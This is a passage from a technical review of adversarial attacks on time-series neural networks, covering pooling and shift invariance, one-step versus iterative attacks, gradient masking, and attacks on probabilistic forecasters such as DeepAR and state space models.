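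Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, also found that averaging can protect image networks. Larger feature maps improved resistance to perturbations when they came before average pooling, but not before max pooling. One of their remedies is to enlarge the input. If this happens inside the network, the attacker still controls only the original pixels, so the remedy is compatible with the finding that enlarged photographs are easier to attack.

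### The cost of ignoring position

Convolution followed by global pooling makes the output nearly independent of where in the series a pattern occurs. In *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness*, Singla, Ge and colleagues (2021) examined how this invariance limits a linear classifier under circular shifts, in which values pushed off one end of the series re-enter at the other. A linear classifier that gives every shifted copy the same label can use only the mean of the series.

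The paper's main example has two classes with one signal each. Both signals are zero everywhere except at one position, where the first is 1 and the second is −1. A classifier that can use position changes its answer only after a perturbation of Euclidean size 1, which is enough to erase the spike. For a shift-invariant linear classifier, a perturbation of size $1/\sqrt{d}$ is enough, where $d$ is the number of values in the signal. With 1,000 values, lowering each value of the first signal by 0.001 brings its mean to zero, which puts it on the decision boundary.

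Singla and colleagues proved that an infinitely wide two-layer convolutional network with global average pooling has the same decision boundary, and trained networks of ordinary width behaved much as predicted. The damaging perturbation here is a constant shift, the opposite extreme from a sawtooth. The example does not carry over directly to z-normalised series, whose means are all zero, so a classifier for them has to rely on its nonlinear layers.

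Another experiment tested the idea on handwritten digits, using a network with one convolutional layer and varying only the padding around the image. Predictions stayed the same after a random shift 18% of the time without padding and 98% of the time with the most padding. The more shift-invariant networks were less accurate under PGD attacks. Padding also changes how many positions the network averages, so the experiment does not separate the effect of shift invariance from that of pooling.

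On synthetic data where each class was a set of random vectors with 2,000 values, fooling a convolutional network took a perturbation roughly a third of the size needed for a fully connected one. The result reversed when the classes were sets of sine waves with different frequencies, and the convolutional network withstood perturbations two to three times as large as the fully connected network did. A shifted sine wave is still a mixture of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, so ignoring position loses little information. Many time-series tasks, such as diagnosing a machine from its vibrations, also depend on frequency, and pooling may help there.

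### A ResNet on 85 datasets

The broadest early evidence on real time series comes from Ismail Fawaz and colleagues. In 2019 they trained a ResNet with global average pooling on each of 85 UCR datasets, then attacked the test series with a budget of 0.1, without using the correct labels. FGSM reduced accuracy by 43.2% on average and BIM by 56.89%. These appear to be percentage points, because the reductions for the small Beef dataset match whole numbers of test series only if they are percentage points.

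The attacks caused large losses of accuracy on practical tasks. On the coffee spectrographs, FGSM lowered accuracy from 100% to 50%, which is chance level for two equally common classes. On spectrographs of Spanish and French hams, BIM lowered it from 80% to 21%. In a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two methods dataset by dataset, BIM was significantly more damaging than FGSM ($p \le 10^{-15}$).

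The perturbations that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues made for the ResNet also transferred to the fully convolutional network of Wang, Yan and Oates, reducing its accuracy by 38.2% with FGSM and 42.8% with BIM. BIM was again significantly better ($p \leq 10^{-7}$). The two networks share filter lengths, pooling and training data, any of which could explain the transfer. The weak transfer of the ResNet's perturbations to the LSTMs in *TSFool* suggests that the perturbations exploit something particular to convolutional networks.

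The study does not include a test of the ResNet without pooling or a test with random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations. Both would help identify the cause. If responses like those in the sawtooth example caused most of the errors, random noise should cause many of them too.

### Short series and synthetic series

ItalyPowerDemand, a dataset of electricity-use series with only 24 steps each, was the second hardest to attack, and fooling the model took a budget of about 0.3. Three of the archive's simulated datasets were also among the six hardest. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggested that a short series gives the attacker fewer values to change. People had designed the simulated classes to look different, so changes too small to see might not be enough to make the model confuse them.

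Rathore, Basak and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted, Targeted and Universal Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Time Series*, published accuracies for individual datasets. They used the pretrained ResNets of Ismail Fawaz and colleagues on 54 datasets with more than two classes, again with a budget of 0.1. A selection shows how poorly length predicts the damage:

| Dataset | Steps | Accuracy before attack | FGSM | BIM | One perturbation for all series |
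|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| synthetic_control (simulated) | 60 | 100% | 94.3% | 94.0% | 99.7% |
| DistalPhalanxTW (bone outlines) | 80 | 74.7% | 0.3% | 0% | 16.3% |
| CBF (simulated) | 128 | 98.9% | 85.0% | 83.7% | 98.3% |
| Two_Patterns (simulated) | 128 | 100% | 98.2% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Fish (fish outlines) | 463 | 97.7% | 12.6% | 3.4% | 13.1% |
| StarLightCurves (star brightness) | 1,024 | 97.2% | 58.8% | 57.7% | 58.5% |

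The bone-outline model, whose series have 80 values each, got nothing right under BIM. The star-brightness model, whose series have 1,024 values each, was still right more than half the time. Series length may matter when everything else is equal, but other differences between the datasets easily outweigh it.

Training set size does not explain the pattern either. The resistant datasets include CBF, with only 30 training series, and Two_Patterns, with 1,000. The smallest training set, DiatomSizeReduction, has 16 series, but its model was only 30% accurate before any attack, so FGSM had little accuracy to remove.

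The distance between classes is a more promising explanation. If two series from different classes never differ by more than $2\epsilon$ at any step, an attacker can turn both into the same series halfway between them, and no classifier can label that series correctly for both. With a budget of 0.1, the threshold is 0.2 standard deviations. The simulated classes differ by large jumps and ramps, while outlines of similar bones or spectrographs of similar foods can be very close. One could check how many series stay within 0.2 of a series from another class at every step. Neither study reports this, so it is unclear how much of the damage any classifier could have avoided.

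### One perturbation for every series

A pattern that activates a filter at every position should work against many different series, because it does not depend on the details of any one. Rathore and colleagues tested a similar idea with a universal perturbation, a single vector that the attacker adds to every series in a dataset.

Their method goes through the training series one at a time, skipping any that the model already misclassifies or on which FGSM cannot fool it. When the current vector fails on a series, the method adds the smallest step along that series' gradient that changes the prediction, then trims the vector to the budget. It stops once the vector fools the model on 90% of the training series or after ten passes.

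The universal perturbation lowered test accuracy on 45 of the 54 datasets but had almost no effect on the simulated ones. On Fish, a perturbation computed from fewer than 10% of the training series fooled the model 70% of the time. On a few datasets, the universal perturbation lowered accuracy more than FGSM, which computes a new perturbation for each series. On MALLAT, accuracy fell from 96.6% to 19.8% with the universal perturbation and to 30.7% with FGSM.

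On a dataset of three kitchen appliances, accuracy fell from 78.9% to 33.3%, the score a model would get by giving every series the same label if the classes were equally common. One would expect this drop if the perturbation raised the same pooled features by similar amounts in every series.

However, nothing in the method makes the vector repeat. Many UCR series are aligned, with the same event at roughly the same step, so the vector may target those steps. Shifting the vector in time would help distinguish the two explanations.

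Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) ran such a test in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*. They designed a perturbation to play on a loop during recording, so it has to work wherever in the loop the recording begins. They attacked two image-style ResNets that take spectrograms as input, which show how a signal's frequencies change over time. One recognised spoken commands and the other identified household devices from their electrical emissions.

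They shifted the perturbation by a random amount at every pass while computing it. With a tenth of the signal's power, the finished perturbation changed 30% to 37% of the correct predictions for speech and 70% to 73% for devices, across all starting points. Without the random shifts, success on speech was 35% at the original alignment and below 15% at any other. Perturbations that work at any position therefore exist, but an attacker who does not optimize for this may well get one that depends on its alignment with the signal.

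This only partly supports the repeated-pattern explanation. The loop is as long as the input, so it need not contain a short repeating pattern. A tenth of the signal's power is also ten times what a budget of 0.1 allows on a z-normalised series. When Coda and colleagues tried the speech perturbation at a higher power on a separate speech-to-text model, it succeeded 50.5% of the time, compared with 48.3% for random noise of the same power.

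### Fast or slow perturbations?

BIM's perturbations often jump back and forth between $+\epsilon$ and $-\epsilon$, which fits the sawtooth example and suggests that the weakness lies in fast, jagged patterns. But *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification with Local Perturbations* (Gu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes FGSM's perturbations as mostly low-frequency square waves. Both shapes come from the sign function. If the gradient keeps its sign for many time steps, the perturbation is a slow square wave, and if the sign alternates, it is a sawtooth. Even a slow square wave has a sharp jump wherever the sign changes.

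An attacker can avoid jumps by adding a penalty for every difference between neighbouring values of the perturbation. Across the UCR archive, this smooth attack fools InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier, about as often as BIM does. The same attack without the penalty succeeds more often on almost every dataset, so jagged patterns help but are not necessary. The comparison with BIM is not quite fair, because the smooth attack does not limit the size of the change at individual steps. Gu and colleagues also ran the smooth attack against InceptionTime on a heartbeat dataset, where it succeeded 82.1% of the time, compared with 78.7% for BIM.

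Their own attack instead filters out slow components. At each iteration, it splits the perturbation into frequencies, removes the lowest quarter and rescales the rest to the original Euclidean size. It also concentrates the changes on the part of the series that best distinguishes the classes. On the heartbeat data, the success rate was 82.60% with the filter and 82.46% without it. Slow components seem to have been unnecessary there, though by Gu and colleagues' measure the filter only reduced them, from 5.39 to 2.41.

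Coda and colleagues filtered the input instead. They trained speech classifiers on recordings with the high frequencies removed and passed perturbed recordings through the same filter. FGSM and an ordinary universal perturbation succeeded about 40% of the time when the filter removed nothing, but less than 20% of the time when it removed everything above 500 Hz. A perturbation whose frequencies matched those of the recordings succeeded at least 32% of the time at every setting. The standard attacks evidently relied on high frequencies, but a lower-frequency perturbation could also work. Some of the drop in success could be due to the change of model, since Coda and colleagues computed all the perturbations on a model trained on unfiltered recordings.

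Medical signals show the opposite pattern. In networks that classify electrocardiograms (ECGs) and electroencephalograms (EEGs), perturbations between 0 and 5 Hz reduce accuracy most steeply. The standard heartbeat recordings used in such tests were originally made at 360 measurements a second, and at that rate one cycle at 5 Hz takes 72 steps. Each final feature of the fully convolutional network can depend on only 14 steps, so a filter in such a network would register the perturbation as a shift or a gentle slope. Frequencies above 5 Hz matter too, because protecting the band from 5 to 20 Hz, which contains much of the heartbeat's main spike, also makes the ECG models more robust.

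For images, *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that errors come mainly from the middle and high frequencies of a perturbation in convolutional networks, and from the low and middle frequencies in transformers. The time-series results are less consistent, and the experiments differ too much in their models, data and attack budgets to rank the frequency bands. But because smooth perturbations succeed and networks can be sensitive to frequencies below 5 Hz, the weakness is unlikely to be limited to fast, jagged patterns. The weakness probably depends on which frequencies a network has learned to use.

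### A convolutional classifier at CERN

A 2026 study at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, tested a network that closely matches the convolution-and-pooling design. The Large Hadron Collider uses bent crystals to steer stray particles into an absorber. Operators align a crystal by rotating it while two monitors record radiation losses. The network, which has two convolutional layers and global average pooling, classifies each window of the readings as correct alignment, a partial effect or no effect.

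In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) attacked this network with PGD. They limited the perturbation to plausible sensor noise, with one component shared by both monitors and a smaller, separate component for each. In their main setting, the two components together could shift a reading by up to 0.12 standard deviations. The predicted label stayed the same in 79.4% of 296 test windows. This effect is much milder than the collapse on many UCR datasets at a similar perturbation limit, but the tasks differ and the CERN attack was more constrained.

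The way the system prepares its input made a large difference. It z-normalises every window and pads short ones with zeros to 630 steps. When Fink and colleagues attacked the prepared input directly, only 9.5% of the windows appeared to survive. When they passed the same perturbations through the real system, 76.7% survived. Normalising after the attack, for example, cancels any constant shift the attacker adds.

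The zero padding also affected the attack's success. With a second software package, the realistic attack failed on 83.8% of windows. When the attacker could also alter the added zeros, it failed on only 71.6%, but restoring the zeros afterwards raised that figure to 91.9%. Many of those perturbations had evidently relied on the padding. This fits the sawtooth example, because padding is flat and the responses to it count towards the average, though padding also gives the attacker more values to change.

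Errors could persist as the window moved. Fink and colleagues optimised one perturbation over 16 consecutive windows of a single scan (numbers 190 to 205), and it changed the label from "correct alignment" to "partial effect" in all of them. They had expected such runs of errors wherever an attack exploits features that do not depend on position. Pooling makes this plausible, because adjacent windows share all but one or two of their readings, so the average hardly changes between them. But they optimised the perturbation for all 16 windows together, so the test does not show whether an error found in one window would persist in the next without this joint optimisation.

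Fink and colleagues then continued training the network on PGD examples, which made it more robust at every budget:

| Shared and separate budgets, in standard deviations | Labels unchanged, original model | Labels unchanged, after further training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.01 | 87.2% | 91.9% |
| 0.10 and 0.02 | 79.4% | 86.2% |
| 0.20 and 0.04 | 39.2% | 57.8% |

The largest gain was 18.6 percentage points, and accuracy on unperturbed windows rose from 93.9% to 94.3%. The filter sizes and pooling did not change, so the improvement came entirely from different weights. At the largest budget, the attack still changed the label in 42% of windows.

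## One-step and many-step attacks compared

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues attacked ResNets using FGSM and BIM with the same budget, and BIM did more damage. A gap like this is evidence about the shape of the loss. If the loss is nearly linear within the budget, the gradient at the original series has the right signs throughout, so one full step finds the worst perturbation. An attack that recomputes the signs can do better when the loss curves, because the signs can then change along the way.

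Adding the next term to the straight-line approximation shows when curvature matters:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_t g_t\,\delta_t + \frac{1}{2}\sum_s\sum_t H_{st}\,\delta_s\,\delta_t.$$

$H_{st}$ measures how much a change at step $t$ alters the gradient at step $s$. Halving the budget halves the linear part but cuts the curved part to a quarter, so the same model can look linear at a small budget and strongly curved at a larger one.

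### A loss that defeats one full step

Suppose an attacker can change two input values by amounts $a$ and $b$, each between −1 and 1, and the loss is

$$L = a + b - 3ab.$$

The gradient is $(1-3b,\; 1-3a)$, which is (1, 1) at the original input, so FGSM moves to the point (1, 1). There the linear part adds 2 to the loss, but the product subtracts 3, so the loss falls from 0 to −1. The maximum is 3, at (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

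BIM with steps of 0.25 does a little better. It moves to (0.25, 0.25), where the loss is 0.31, and then to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 0.25 and both gradients have turned negative. It then steps back and keeps alternating between these two points. Because $a$ and $b$ start equal, their gradients are always equal, so the attack keeps $a$ and $b$ equal at every step.

The same steps succeed from (0.5, −0.1), where the gradient is (1.3, −0.5). The attack therefore raises $a$ and lowers $b$, and after four steps it reaches (1, −1), where the loss is 3. About 88% of starting points drawn at random from the square lead to one of the two maxima.

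With a budget of 0.1 instead of 1, a single step raises this loss by 0.17, the most any perturbation within that budget can. One step remains the best attack for any budget up to 1/3.

### Where the curvature comes from

An LSTM contains products much like $ab$. The new content of a cell is the input gate times the candidate, $i\tilde{c}$, and changing both at once gives

$$(i+\Delta i)(\tilde{c}+\Delta\tilde{c}) - i\tilde{c} = \tilde{c}\,\Delta i + i\,\Delta\tilde{c} + \Delta i\,\Delta\tilde{c}.$$

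Suppose the gate starts at 0.5 and the candidate at 0.1, and an attacker who wants to lower their product can shift the gate by up to 0.2 and the candidate by up to 0.3. Because the candidate starts positive, one full gradient step lowers both values and gives 0.3 × (−0.2) = −0.06. Once the candidate is negative, though, raising the gate lowers the product further, so the best result is 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.14. With steps a quarter as large, the attack takes eight steps to reach that result, because the first two move the gate the wrong way. Stopping after four would leave the product at −0.10. In a real LSTM the gate and the candidate share their inputs, so an attacker has less freedom than this.

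Some products of gate values are nonlinear, but their gradients don't change sign. For example, if 50 forget gates each rise from 0.95 to 0.97, the share of an old cell value that survives all of them rises from 7.7% to 21.8%. A linear estimate gives 15.8%. In such cases, a one-step attack moves in the right direction and does more damage than the first-order approximation predicts.

Saturating units mainly affect the size of the gradient. The hyperbolic tangent and the logistic function are increasing functions, so a single unit never reverses the gradient's sign. The sign can reverse only if several paths from the same input value have opposite effects on the loss. If the strongest path is saturated at the original series, the weaker paths determine the sign there, and the sign can flip once the perturbation moves the strongest path out of saturation.

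A ReLU's gradient is zero while its input is negative and jumps to one when the input becomes positive. If $2\epsilon$ is subtracted from the output of the earlier filter (1, −2, 1) before the ReLU, a flat series gives every ReLU a negative input. The gradient is then zero, so FGSM and BIM leave the series unchanged, even though adding a sawtooth would raise the pooled feature by $\epsilon$. PGD starts from a random perturbation, which makes the ReLU's input positive at about one position in twelve, so the gradient is no longer zero.

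### One step against ten on time series

*GENADA* (Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues, 2026) compares FGSM with a ten-step version of it, equivalent to BIM, on three two-class UCR datasets, using perturbation budgets of 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data. The targets were an LSTM, ResCNN (a convolutional network with residual connections) and PatchTST (a transformer that reads the series in short segments). The table gives the share of predictions that changed under one step and under ten.

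| Dataset | LSTM | ResCNN | PatchTST |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | 36% → 11% | 38% → 89% | 38% → 67% |
| GunPoint | 53% → 82% | 6% → 99% | 88% → 97% |
| Strawberry | 82% → 87% | 23% → 97% | 63% → 89% |

Averaged over the datasets, FGSM changed 22% of ResCNN's predictions and the ten-step attack changed 95%, so ResCNN's loss must curve sharply within these budgets. A researcher who used only FGSM would have ranked ResCNN the hardest of the three models to fool, although it was the easiest to fool with the ten-step attack. The budgets are three to four times the usual 0.1, so the gap would probably be smaller in most UCR experiments. The results don't show whether ReLU switches or something else caused the curvature.

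### When one step appears to win

On PowerCons, the LSTM shows the opposite result, with one step changing three times as many predictions as ten. When a many-step attack does worse than FGSM, the cause is a poor search. Under the same budget, a many-step attack will do at least as well as FGSM on every series if it takes a full-size first step, which reaches the same point as FGSM, and keeps the most damaging point it finds.

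The step size may explain this result. An attack with $n$ steps of size $\alpha$ can move a value by at most $n\alpha$, so ten steps of 0.005 use at most half of a 0.1 budget, while FGSM uses all of it wherever the gradient isn't zero. If $n\alpha$ equals the budget, a value whose gradient changes sign even once cannot reach the limit. Very large steps can jump back and forth across a peak in the loss. Baronov and colleagues allowed step sizes from a tenth of the budget to the full budget, but did not report the one used in this run.

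The small steps may also have stopped at a local maximum of the loss that FGSM jumped over, or the LSTM's gradients may have been misleading. Damaging perturbations certainly existed, because Baronov and colleagues also trained a separate network to generate perturbations, and its iterative version changed 67% of the LSTM's predictions. The same doubts apply to *On the Susceptibility and Robustness of Time Series Models* (2023), which reports that FGSM was stronger than PGD.

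A many-step attack can also have an unfair advantage over a one-step attack if it uses a larger budget. *Federated Learning for Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) gives a PGD update that moves every value by the full $\epsilon$ at each step and shows no projection back into the budget. In *Concealed Adversarial attacks on neural networks for sequential data*, Sokerin, Anikin and colleagues (2025) also use $\epsilon$ as the size of one step, and the update as printed doesn't limit the total change. They tried a step size of 0.03, at which forty steps could move a value by 1.2.

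### Checking whether an attack is strong enough

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, set out checks for telling a robust model from a weak attack. They advise against ever using FGSM as the only attack, because Goodfellow and colleagues designed it to demonstrate that networks are nearly linear, not to measure robustness. Applying the checks to BIM on the toy loss, with steps of 0.25 from zero, shows why one alone isn't enough:

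| Check | What it can detect | Result on the toy loss |
|---|---|---|
| Double the number of steps | An attack that stopped too early | The loss stays at 0.31 |
| Restart from random points | A poor starting point | About 88% of starts reach 3 |
| Allow a very large budget | A search that is stuck or has no gradient | The loss stays at 0.31, although it now has no upper limit |
| Compare with black-box attacks or random search | Gradients that point the wrong way | About 46% of random points in the square beat 0.31 |
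| Estimate the gradient by finite differences | Wrong or missing gradients | The estimate matches the gradient exactly |

Doubling the number of steps does not reveal a problem here, because the attack has converged to the wrong point. In other cases, adding steps exposes a serious error. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) re-examined an ensemble of image classifiers with a reported accuracy of 48% under attack. Tripling the step size lowered this to 26%. Accuracy then fell to 20% with 50 steps and to 10% with 250, after which more steps made no difference.

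*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) introduced APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On adversarially trained image models, APGD reached a higher loss than PGD with momentum did at any of seven fixed step sizes.

Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points work well. The large-budget check works because an attacker with no limit on the size of the change can replace a series with one from another class. If some predictions stay correct even then, the attack has failed to find changes that must exist.

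*Keep It Real* (2025) applied the black-box check to a defence that compresses images before classifying them. One compression model resisted attacks that used gradients through the defence but failed against black-box attacks, which showed that its apparent robustness came from gradient masking. Black-box attacks need many queries, because each one yields less information than a gradient. Sokerin and colleagues gave their black-box attack at least 1,300 steps and their gradient attacks at least 40. Random search alone is a weak test on long series, where random changes mostly cancel out.

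Finite differences estimate the gradient from the loss itself:

$$g_t \approx \frac{L(x + \eta e_t) - L(x - \eta e_t)}{2\eta},$$

where $e_t$ selects time step $t$ and $\eta$ is a small change. This takes two runs of the model per time step, or 300 for a GunPoint series of 150 values, which is cheap compared with doing the same for a large photograph. A very small $\eta$ tests whether the program computes the derivative correctly, though rounding errors spoil the estimate if $\eta$ is too small. A larger $\eta$, closer to the budget, smooths over narrow bumps and can reveal a slope that the exact gradient misses. On the toy loss, the estimate is right at any $\eta$ because the loss is linear in $a$ when $b$ is fixed. The gradient there is correct, and following it from zero still fails.

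These checks have not become routine. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that flaws still often make tests of attacks unreliable, and presents AttackBench, a standard procedure for finding the implementations that best expose a model's worst case. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, combines screening for masked gradients with more than 50 attacks, but his review found no single procedure that covers both fixed and randomised models.

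### How gradients become masked

Athalye and colleagues distinguished three ways in which defences make gradients unusable:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, because of an operation without a useful derivative or a rounding problem.
- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the model or its preprocessing is random.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very deep or repeated computation.

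Attackers can work around some obstacles to computing useful gradients. If a preprocessing step rounds the readings, the attacker can run it normally in the forward pass, then compute the gradient as if the step left the series unchanged. If the model is random, the attacker can average gradients over many runs. If the computation includes a deep loop, the attacker can sometimes rewrite the input in terms of other variables whose gradients don't have to pass through the loop.

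An LSTM's gradients can fade even when the model has no defence, as they did in Gong and Poellabauer's speech model. In undefended convolutional networks, they can disappear completely. *Busting the Paper Ballot* examined ordinary networks trained to recognise marks on scanned ballots. On the simpler of two datasets, a small ResNet's gradient was exactly zero at PGD's first step for all 1,000 images tested, while a linear classifier's was never zero.

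Some predictions did not change even under unlimited perturbations because the model was extremely confident. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the class scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the correct label, written as 1 for the right class and 0 for the other. When the computer rounds the probabilities to exactly 1 and 0, this difference is zero, and so is every input gradient. Computing the loss from the scores before the softmax fixed the problem, because the gradient of that loss stays nonzero however confident the model is. Time-series classifiers that reach 100% accuracy on easy datasets could have the same problem, and replacing the loss is a simple way to check.

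### Why training on one-step attacks misleads

Adversarial training with FGSM can lead a model to mask its gradients. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* that such training can succeed in two ways. The model can become robust to every perturbation within the budget, or its loss can curve so sharply around each training example that the one-step attack produces a harmless perturbation while damaging ones remain nearby. Training favors neither outcome because it measures the loss only at the input the one-step attack produces.

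One-step adversarial training made the gradients of Inception v3, an image classifier, less informative. A one-step attack caused errors on 69.6% of images before the training and 26.6% after it, but perturbations computed on a different, undefended model still caused errors on 36.3% after the training. The trained model's gradients were larger than the ordinary model's, so its loss wasn't flat. But the cosine similarity between one-step and many-step perturbations, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular, fell from 0.13 to 0.02.

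During FGSM training, accuracy under PGD can suddenly drop to zero, which *Fast is better than free* (2020) named catastrophic overfitting. In the runs that *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) describes, this happened around the thirteenth pass through the data, just as accuracy under FGSM jumped, so anyone tracking only FGSM accuracy would have seen an improvement.

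*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) found that, without early stopping, models trained with FGSM had 0.00% accuracy under attack, while models trained with ten-step PGD had 50.48%. Starting FGSM from a random point helps at small budgets, but accuracy under attack still collapses at larger budgets or step sizes. The paper attributes the benefit to a shorter average perturbation, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

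*Making Brain-Computer Interfaces More Secure* (2026) describes an adversarially trained classifier of brain recordings that reached 99.92% accuracy under FGSM, and calls this strong robustness. A model that has only learned to resist FGSM could get the same score, and testing with a many-step attack or a transferred perturbation would help to tell the two apart. There is less reason for this doubt about the CERN network, because Fink and colleagues trained it on PGD examples. But they also measured the improvement with PGD, and Carlini and colleagues warn that testing with the same attack used in training probably overestimates robustness. Many-step training doesn't always prevent gradient masking, either. Talluri cites a 2025 finding that TRADES, a well-established form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some combinations of batch size, learning rate and the weight it gives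 to robustness.

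## Forecasting: predictions fed back and overlapping windows

An attacker can try to make a forecast as wrong as possible or to push it in a chosen direction. For a one-step forecast $\hat{y}$ and an outcome $y$, the input gradient of the squared error is

$$g_t = 2(\hat{y} - y)\,\frac{\partial \hat{y}}{\partial x_t}.$$

The second factor depends only on the model and its input, but the first also depends on the outcome, which nobody knows when the model makes its forecast. An attacker who wants the largest error therefore has to guess whether the forecast is already too high or too low, because pushing it the wrong way at first reduces the error. An attacker who wants to move the forecast in a particular direction, such as lowering a forecast of tomorrow's electricity demand, needs only the second factor.

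Many forecasters also use each prediction as the next input, which gives an error a second way to spread.

### How an error spreads over the horizon

The simplest model of this kind multiplies the latest value by a constant:

$$\hat{x}_{T+1} = \varphi\, x_T, \qquad \hat{x}_{T+2} = \varphi\, \hat{x}_{T+1}, \qquad \dots$$

If the first prediction is off by $e$, the second is off by $\varphi e$ and the $n$-th by $\varphi^{\,n-1} e$. With $e = 1$ and a horizon of 24 steps, the errors are:

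| $\varphi$ | 1st prediction | 10th | 24th | Average over all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 1 | 2.4 | 9.0 | 3.7 |

This model has no hidden state, so the error grows only because the model takes its own predictions as input. In a model with a hidden state, the error also grows while the network reads the window, and the attacker can add to it at every step. Once the forecast begins, the attacker adds nothing more, and each prediction carries the existing error into the next input.

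A recurrent forecaster can shrink disturbances in the first phase and amplify them in the second. Take

$$h_t = 0.5\,h_{t-1} + x_t, \qquad \hat{x}_{t+1} = 0.6\,h_t.$$

While the model reads real data, an earlier disturbance halves at every step. During the forecast, $0.6\,h_{t-1}$ replaces $x_t$, so the update becomes $h_t = 1.1\,h_{t-1}$ and the disturbance grows by 10% a step. Control engineers call the first case open-loop and the second closed-loop. The weights are reasonable, since they give exact forecasts for a series that grows by 10% a step, and the task itself requires the amplification, as it does with chaotic systems.

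During training, developers often feed the model recorded values instead of its own predictions, so training may never include the feedback loop. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (Yoon, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes the resulting mismatch, known as exposure bias. At test time the model's own outputs become its inputs, which may differ from the training data, and the errors can propagate. A forecaster that outputs the whole horizon at once avoids this problem.

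### Gradients through random samples

Some forecasters feed random draws from their predictions back in as inputs. At each step, DeepAR, a recurrent forecaster in Amazon SageMaker, outputs the mean and standard deviation of a distribution, draws a value from it and uses that value as the next input. Repeating the whole sequence gives many possible futures, and the model forecasts any quantity by averaging it over them. An attacker therefore needs the gradient of an average over random paths.

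Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, compared two ways to get it. The score-function method computes how the probability of each sampled path changes with the input, and weights that change by the quantity under attack. The reparametrisation method writes each draw as

$$y_i = \mu(h_i) + \eta_i\,\sigma(h_i),$$

where $\eta_i$ is standard normal noise that does not depend on the input. With the noise held fixed, the whole path is an ordinary differentiable function of the input, and backpropagation works as usual.

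A small example shows why reparametrisation is better. Suppose a price forecast is 100 plus the perturbation plus noise $\eta$ with a standard deviation of 1, so the true gradient is 1. Reparametrisation returns exactly 1 on every sample. At zero perturbation, the score-function estimate from one sample is $(100 + \eta)\,\eta$, which averages 1 but has a standard deviation of about 100. Dang-Nhu and colleagues used 50 samples in their stock-market attacks, and averaging over that many would only reduce the standard deviation to about 14.

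The attack limited the Euclidean size of the relative changes, $\sqrt{\sum_t (\delta_t/x_t)^2}$, rather than the change at each step. The stock model, an LSTM with 25 units, read 241 daily prices of a company in the S&P 500 index and forecast the next ten. A limit of 0.1 allows every price to change by 0.64%. At that limit, the attack changed about 80% of buy, sell or uncertain decisions to the one the attacker wanted. The score-function attack succeeded in 16% fewer cases.

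A limit of 0.016, or 0.1% per price, was enough to make a trading strategy lose money. The strategy bought the stocks with the highest forecasts and sold those with the lowest. This result depends on an attacker who could alter every stock's price history and who knew each stock's actual future return, which the attacker reversed to set the target. Reversing the model's own forecast would have been a fairer test.

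The electricity task used a three-layer DeepAR model that read 168 hours of consumption and forecast the next 24. The attacker tried to raise or lower the forecast for hour 18 by half. With the perturbation limited to 0.8, about 6% per reading, the median forecast fell by 20% in the lowering attack and rose by 15% in the raising attack. With a limit of 1.0, 70% of forecasts fell by at least 20%.

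The lowered forecasts often followed the original closely for the first few hours and then fell below it. This could be because an error grew through the feedback loop, or because the attack's objective depended only on the eighteenth hour. Running the same attack on a model that outputs all 24 hours at once would help distinguish the two explanations.

Yoon and colleagues later used this attack on DeepAR models and found that adding random noise to the training data generally made the models much more robust. In contrast, Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training with noise did little to improve robustness on handwritten digits.

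### Open-loop and closed-loop instability

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, worked out how both regimes contribute to the damage. They studied Spacetime, a state space model in which an encoder reads the window and passes its output to a decoder, which then generates the forecast by predicting its own future inputs. For the analysis they reduced the model to one encoder layer and one decoder layer and removed the nonlinear parts, so the forecast is a matrix $M$ times the window. For a window of $T$ values and a horizon of $H$ steps, with both counted from zero, the effect of input $j$ on forecast step $i$ is

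$$M_{ij} = \bar{C}\,(\bar{A} + \bar{B}\bar{K})^{i} \sum_{k=j}^{T-1} \bar{A}^{\,T-1-k}\,\bar{B}\,C\,A^{k-j}B.$$

Reading from the right, each factor is one stage of a perturbation's journey:

- $B$ brings the perturbed value into the encoder's state, and $A^{k-j}$ carries it forward to step $k$.
- $C$ and $\bar{B}$ pass it to the decoder, and $\bar{A}^{\,T-1-k}$ carries it to the end of the window. The sum covers every step at which this handover can happen.
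- $\bar{K}$ predicts the decoder's next input from its state, so each forecast step multiplies the state by $\bar{A} + \bar{B}\bar{K}$. Finally, $\bar{C}$ turns the state into a forecast.

If the perturbation has a Euclidean size of at most 1, the largest possible change in the forecast is the largest singular value of $M$. Anand and Pappas bound it by

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{H}}\,\lVert M\rVert_1 \;\le\; \sigma_{\max}(M) \;\le\; \sqrt{T}\,\lVert M\rVert_1,$$

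where $\lVert M\rVert_1$ is the summed absolute effect, over the whole forecast, of the single most influential input value.

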